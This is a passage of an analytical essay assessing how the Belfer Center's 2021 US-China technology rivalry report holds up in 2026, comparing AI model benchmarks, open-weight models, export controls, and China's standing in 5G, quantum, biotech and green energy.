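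Some scholars in Beijing shared Nye's view of alliances. On 30 January 2022, Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies posted a study of technological *decoupling*, the cutting of trade and research ties between the two countries. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reported that the researchers, led by the institute's president, Wang Jisi, compared the countries in information technology, AI and aerospace. They expected decoupling to hurt both countries, but China more. According to Asia Times, they feared that Washington would form a technology alliance with the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, making it harder for China to obtain equipment and keep its talent.

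The institute removed the study within a week, according to Normile's (2022) *Science* article, *A Beijing think tank offered a frank review of China's technological weaknesses*. Asia Times dates the removal to the Thursday after publication, once media in Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States had covered the study. Outsiders have offered guesses about the motive. Asia Times mentions commentators who thought Beijing didn't want to see predictions of defeat. The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China's tech deficiencies get deleted?* suggests another reason, that the study openly raised the question of whether China could find its own technological path without America to follow.

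The study was about the rivalry in general, not the Harvard report. The researchers had little to gain at home from admitting weakness, so their judgement is worth taking seriously. The deletion is evidence about Chinese politics, but it doesn't make the study more accurate.

### Whether the contest is a race

By 2026 several analysts were objecting to the word "race" in the way American politicians and companies talked about AI, though none of them was replying to the Belfer report. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, rejects the idea of a contest with one finish line and one winner, because the United States and China are taking different paths. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that even a real race would not be worth running.

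Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) gives the fullest explanation. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the think tank, said that American companies are preoccupied with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do essentially any mental work a human can, while China's leaders mostly want to use AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. David Edelman, a former White House official, agreed that "race" was too simple and said that people in both countries used the word to advance their own aims. He thought the important question was which country would spread AI through its economy, and that China was already "wiring the factory floor" while Americans watched test scores.

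Chan and Edelman agree with Ding that diffusion matters, but they are much more impressed by China's efforts at it. Their account is closer to the report's implementation scenario than to Ding's claim of a diffusion deficit, although it describes China's priorities more than measured results.

The objection does apply to "The Great Tech Rivalry", which describes an "AI race" and calls China "the world's undisputed No. 1" in many races. This language has some basis. The report quotes Xi Jinping describing technological innovation as a "main battleground", and Edelman himself thinks the idea of a race is more deeply rooted in China than in America. The objection also affects some chapters more than others. China's share of the world's solar panels is the same whether or not anybody is racing, but a ranking in AI depends on what the two countries are trying to do. The report compares their users,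 patents, citations and gold medals on the assumption that they want the same thing.

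## How the report's judgements stand in 2026

By December 2026, half of the report's ten-year horizon had passed. Of its dated forecasts about AI, only the one about highly cited papers in 2025 has reached its date. The forecasts that China will become a top-tier chipmaker by 2030 and outspend the United States on research within a decade are still years from their deadlines, as is the general claim that China will overtake America in technologies where it trails.

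### Language models and compute

The report's AI chapter does not discuss large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which came out after the report. A language model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Companies used to build separate systems to translate, answer questions and write code, but one language model can do all of these.

The chapter also leaves out compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Developers found that language models improve fairly predictably when they train larger ones on more data, so a company that can get enough advanced chips can buy much of the improvement it wants. In their summary, Allison and colleagues quote Schmidt's warning that China might have "stronger computing infrastructure" in the 2030s, but their five kinds of AI indicator include no figures for it.

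Adding compute would have helped the American case, but it could also have misled readers, because Chinese developers stayed fairly close with far less of it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about five times as much compute to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model of January 2025. Yet R1 scored 139 on Epoch's capabilities index and GPT-4 scored 126. Elon Musk's company xAI may have used over a hundred times as much compute for its Grok 4 model as DeepSeek used for R1, though Epoch labels that estimate speculative.

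### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI's index combines many tests into one scale. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and the best Chinese models about 145. According to Epoch, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of about nine points equals seven or eight months of progress.

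CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got a similar result in May 2026, when it put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two benchmarks that developers could not have trained on.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) quotes the index as finding that the two countries had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", and reports that Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. By contrast, Epoch found no Chinese model in the lead at any point up to the end of 2025.

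The two estimates probably differ because they measure different things. The previous year's AI Index compared the countries on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two anonymous answers. If the 2.7% comes from the same kind of scale, where top models score around 1,500, it is a lead of about 40 points, and visitors would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. People asking everyday questions may barely notice a difference that is clear on hard problems. A percentage of an arbitrary scale also can't be converted into months.

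*China narrowing AI gap with US*, published in the state newspaper China Daily in October 2026, put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record. That is higher than the 2.7% figure, so the newspaper either used another measure or was wrong about the record.

The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model's standing against American models depends heavily on the test. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead and that it beat the best Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, reported that K3 came third on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5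 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published.

The British and American government institutes then tested K3's hacking ability in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to between 28 and 29. The institutes also gave K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never took full control by running code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. These tests cover only one field, but they are a good reason not to call K3 level with the best models based on its coding scores.

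Expert opinion in October 2026 was close to the measurements. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told a Harvard forum that the American lead was "somewhere in the order of six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Ylli Bajraktari, the other speaker, agreed that America was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". His view isn't fully independent of the report's, since he ran the NSCAI's staff under Schmidt and now heads a think tank that Schmidt founded.

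A month later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China argued that nobody could still assume a six-month lead in cybersecurity. Their main example was a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September an American developer had found it about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The finding is worrying because anyone can download Zhipu's model, but a five-month gap is weak evidence against a six-month lead.

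The best estimate is therefore that China trails by four to eight months. Allison and Schmidt were right in 2020 that America's lead would be narrow. But the five years they gave that lead ended in August 2025, and China had still not passed the United States more than a year later.

### Open-weight models and deployment

China leads more clearly in *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, adapt and run. CAISI judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out, though behind the leading American models. K3 then beat it in the cyber tests. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026.

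Chinese models also compete on price. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the cheap American model that offered the best value, V4 cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The House committees took evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and concluded that American firms were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good. They found no American open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance.

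The committees describe this as a deliberate strategy. Beijing has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds help developers absorb heavy losses. The committees wanted Congress to act and often sound alarmed, but companies' reasons for choosing cheap models don't depend on Beijing's motives. Lauryn Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, also warned that America, having bet on frontier models, could be losing ground to the cheaper alternative.

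How much this matters depends on how many people need the best model. In Sweet's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman compares AI models to cars. Racing drivers care whether a car can do 500 miles an hour, but almost everyone else is happy with 100. He thinks the very best model is essential for cybersecurity and military espionage, but most users can get by with a much weaker one. If he is right, a six-month lead matters a great deal to an intelligence agency but very little to a food delivery company.

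Chinese companies concentrate on putting AI to use partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's policy, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. According to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of the AI Index, China leads in industrial robots, while the United States produced 50 leading AI models to China's 30 and attracted $285.9 billion in private investment.

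### The fork and the citation forecast

The report considered two scenarios for AI, depending on whether breakthroughs or implementation mattered more. So far breakthroughs have mattered more, and American companies have led, as the report predicted for that scenario. But it did not foresee how quickly the breakthroughs would spread. Chinese developers now match a new American model within months and often release their own for free.

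Some of that speed comes from copying. The House committees say federal investigators found major Chinese developers using fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce the models' abilities. This method, called *distillation*, is a cheap way to stay close behind a leader. It is much less useful for overtaking one, because a developer that has caught up has no better model to copy.

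The forecast about the most heavily cited 1% of AI papers has probably come true. Caixin Global's summary gives China 41% of "top papers", though that may not be exactly the same group. More importantly, citations are now a worse guide to AI strength than they were in 2021. China moved up the citation rankings as expected, yet American companies still built the best models. Companies now do much of the most important work and have good commercial reasons not to publish it.

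Schmidt's view has changed considerably. In May 2024, less than three years after the report used his words to call China a full-spectrum peer, he said that America was two or three years ahead in AI. A year later, he and Selina Xu wrote in the New York Times that China was level or pulling ahead in a variety of technologies, including at the AI frontier. The models changed in that year, but shifts this large are a reason to treat any single verdict of his with caution. Allison moderated the October 2026 forum, but the Crimson's article quotes no estimate from him.

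### Export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the main American designer of AI chips, responded with slightly weaker versions that stayed within the limits, and a year later the department restricted those too. In December 2024 it also restricted the fast memory that AI chips need.

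The Trump administration was less consistent. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200. The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Those companies had previously been able to rent chips abroad that they could not import.

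Sullivan attributes America's lead largely to its access to advanced chips. He says China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40%. If those two figures are comparable, about nine-tenths of China's effective supply came through gaps in the controls. Sullivan helped run the policy, so he has an interest in its success, but his figures reflect poorly on it. They also suggest that the new rule could hurt Chinese developers more than the earlier ones did. In September 2026, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* carried a headline that China was closing the gap. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

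The controls have also given Chinese firms a reason to buy Chinese chips. In 2023 Huawei surprised Washington with a phone containing a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, which had not yet commercialised that process when the report appeared. TSMC had started making 7-nanometre chips in 2018, five years earlier. That gap matches the estimate that TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, gave in the report, so SMIC was keeping pace but not obviously catching up. SMIC had developed the process before the October 2022 rules, so it is hard to credit the rules with the achievement.

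Allison and colleagues called a complete cut-off "self-sabotaging" because American companies would lose their biggest market. For Nvidia at least, this danger proved smaller than it looked. According to its accounts, its revenue grew almost fivefold between the financial years 2022 and 2025, while China's share of it fell from 26% to 13%. Customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make. But the US government never imposed a complete cut-off. Nvidia was still selling to China for most of this period, and the controls did not cover most ordinary chips. The warning might still prove right if Chinese chipmakers develop in a protected home market and then compete abroad.

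### The other technologies

China kept its lead in 5G. Its industry ministry reported 4.25 million base stations at the end of 2024, six times as many as four years earlier. The report quoted Schmidt's warning that this head start would make the next generation of technology giants Chinese, but that has not happened. The most important new technology companies of the past five years are American AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products work well over older networks.

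The two countries are still close in quantum computing. Google introduced a 105-qubit processor called Willow in December 2024 and used it to show that errors could fall as a machine grew, a long-standing goal of the field. Three months later, a Chinese team published results from a processor of the same size. China's lead in quantum communication may matter less than the report implies, since America's National Security Agency recommends protecting secrets with new mathematical codes instead of quantum links.

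The report's best example in biotechnology has held up well. American regulators approved the CAR-T treatment from Nanjing Legend and Johnson & Johnson in February 2022, and it earned almost $1 billion in 2024. The Chinese breakthrough was real, and an American company now sells the treatment around the world, but this doesn't confirm the report's prediction that China would dominate the technology.

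The report was most clearly right about green energy. It projected that by 2028 China would make nearly six electric vehicles for every one made in the United States. In sales, the ratio was already about seven to one in 2024. Chinese buyers bought more than 11 million electric cars that year, nearly two-thirds of the world total, according to the International Energy Agency. Americans bought about 1.6 million. China also has more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of making solar panels.

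According to the OECD, China's total spending on research and development, adjusted for price differences, was about 96% of the American level in 2023, up from 90% in the report's figures for 2020. The forecast that China would take the lead by 2031 therefore looks likely to prove right, and China may do so sooner.

### Why later scorecards disagree

In June 2025 the Belfer Center published a new comparison, the *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*. It covers 25 countries and five fields: AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum technology. The United States came first in all five and China second overall. The index found the narrowest gap in biotechnology and identified it as the field where China had the best chance of overtaking the United States. The 2021 report had called America the uncontested leader in that field.

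The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, reached almost the opposite result in the December 2025 edition of its *Critical Technology Tracker*. It put China first in 66 of 74 technologies and the United States first in the other eight.

Both can be right, because the Australian tracker counts research papers. For each technology, it takes the most heavily cited 10% of papers from the previous five years and calculates each country's share. This is a good measure of where scientists are doing influential work, and perhaps of what a country will be able to do later. It doesn't count factories, investment, finished products or discoveries that companies keep secret.

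The Belfer index combines many kinds of evidence, including money, skilled people and industrial capacity. It gives semiconductors the most weight and quantum technology the least, which favours the United States and its allies. It also leaves out green energy and 5G, the two fields in which the 2021 report found China furthest ahead. Including them would probably have narrowed the American lead. But the centre publishes its weights, which the 2021 report did not do, so readers who disagree with them can recalculate the result with their own.
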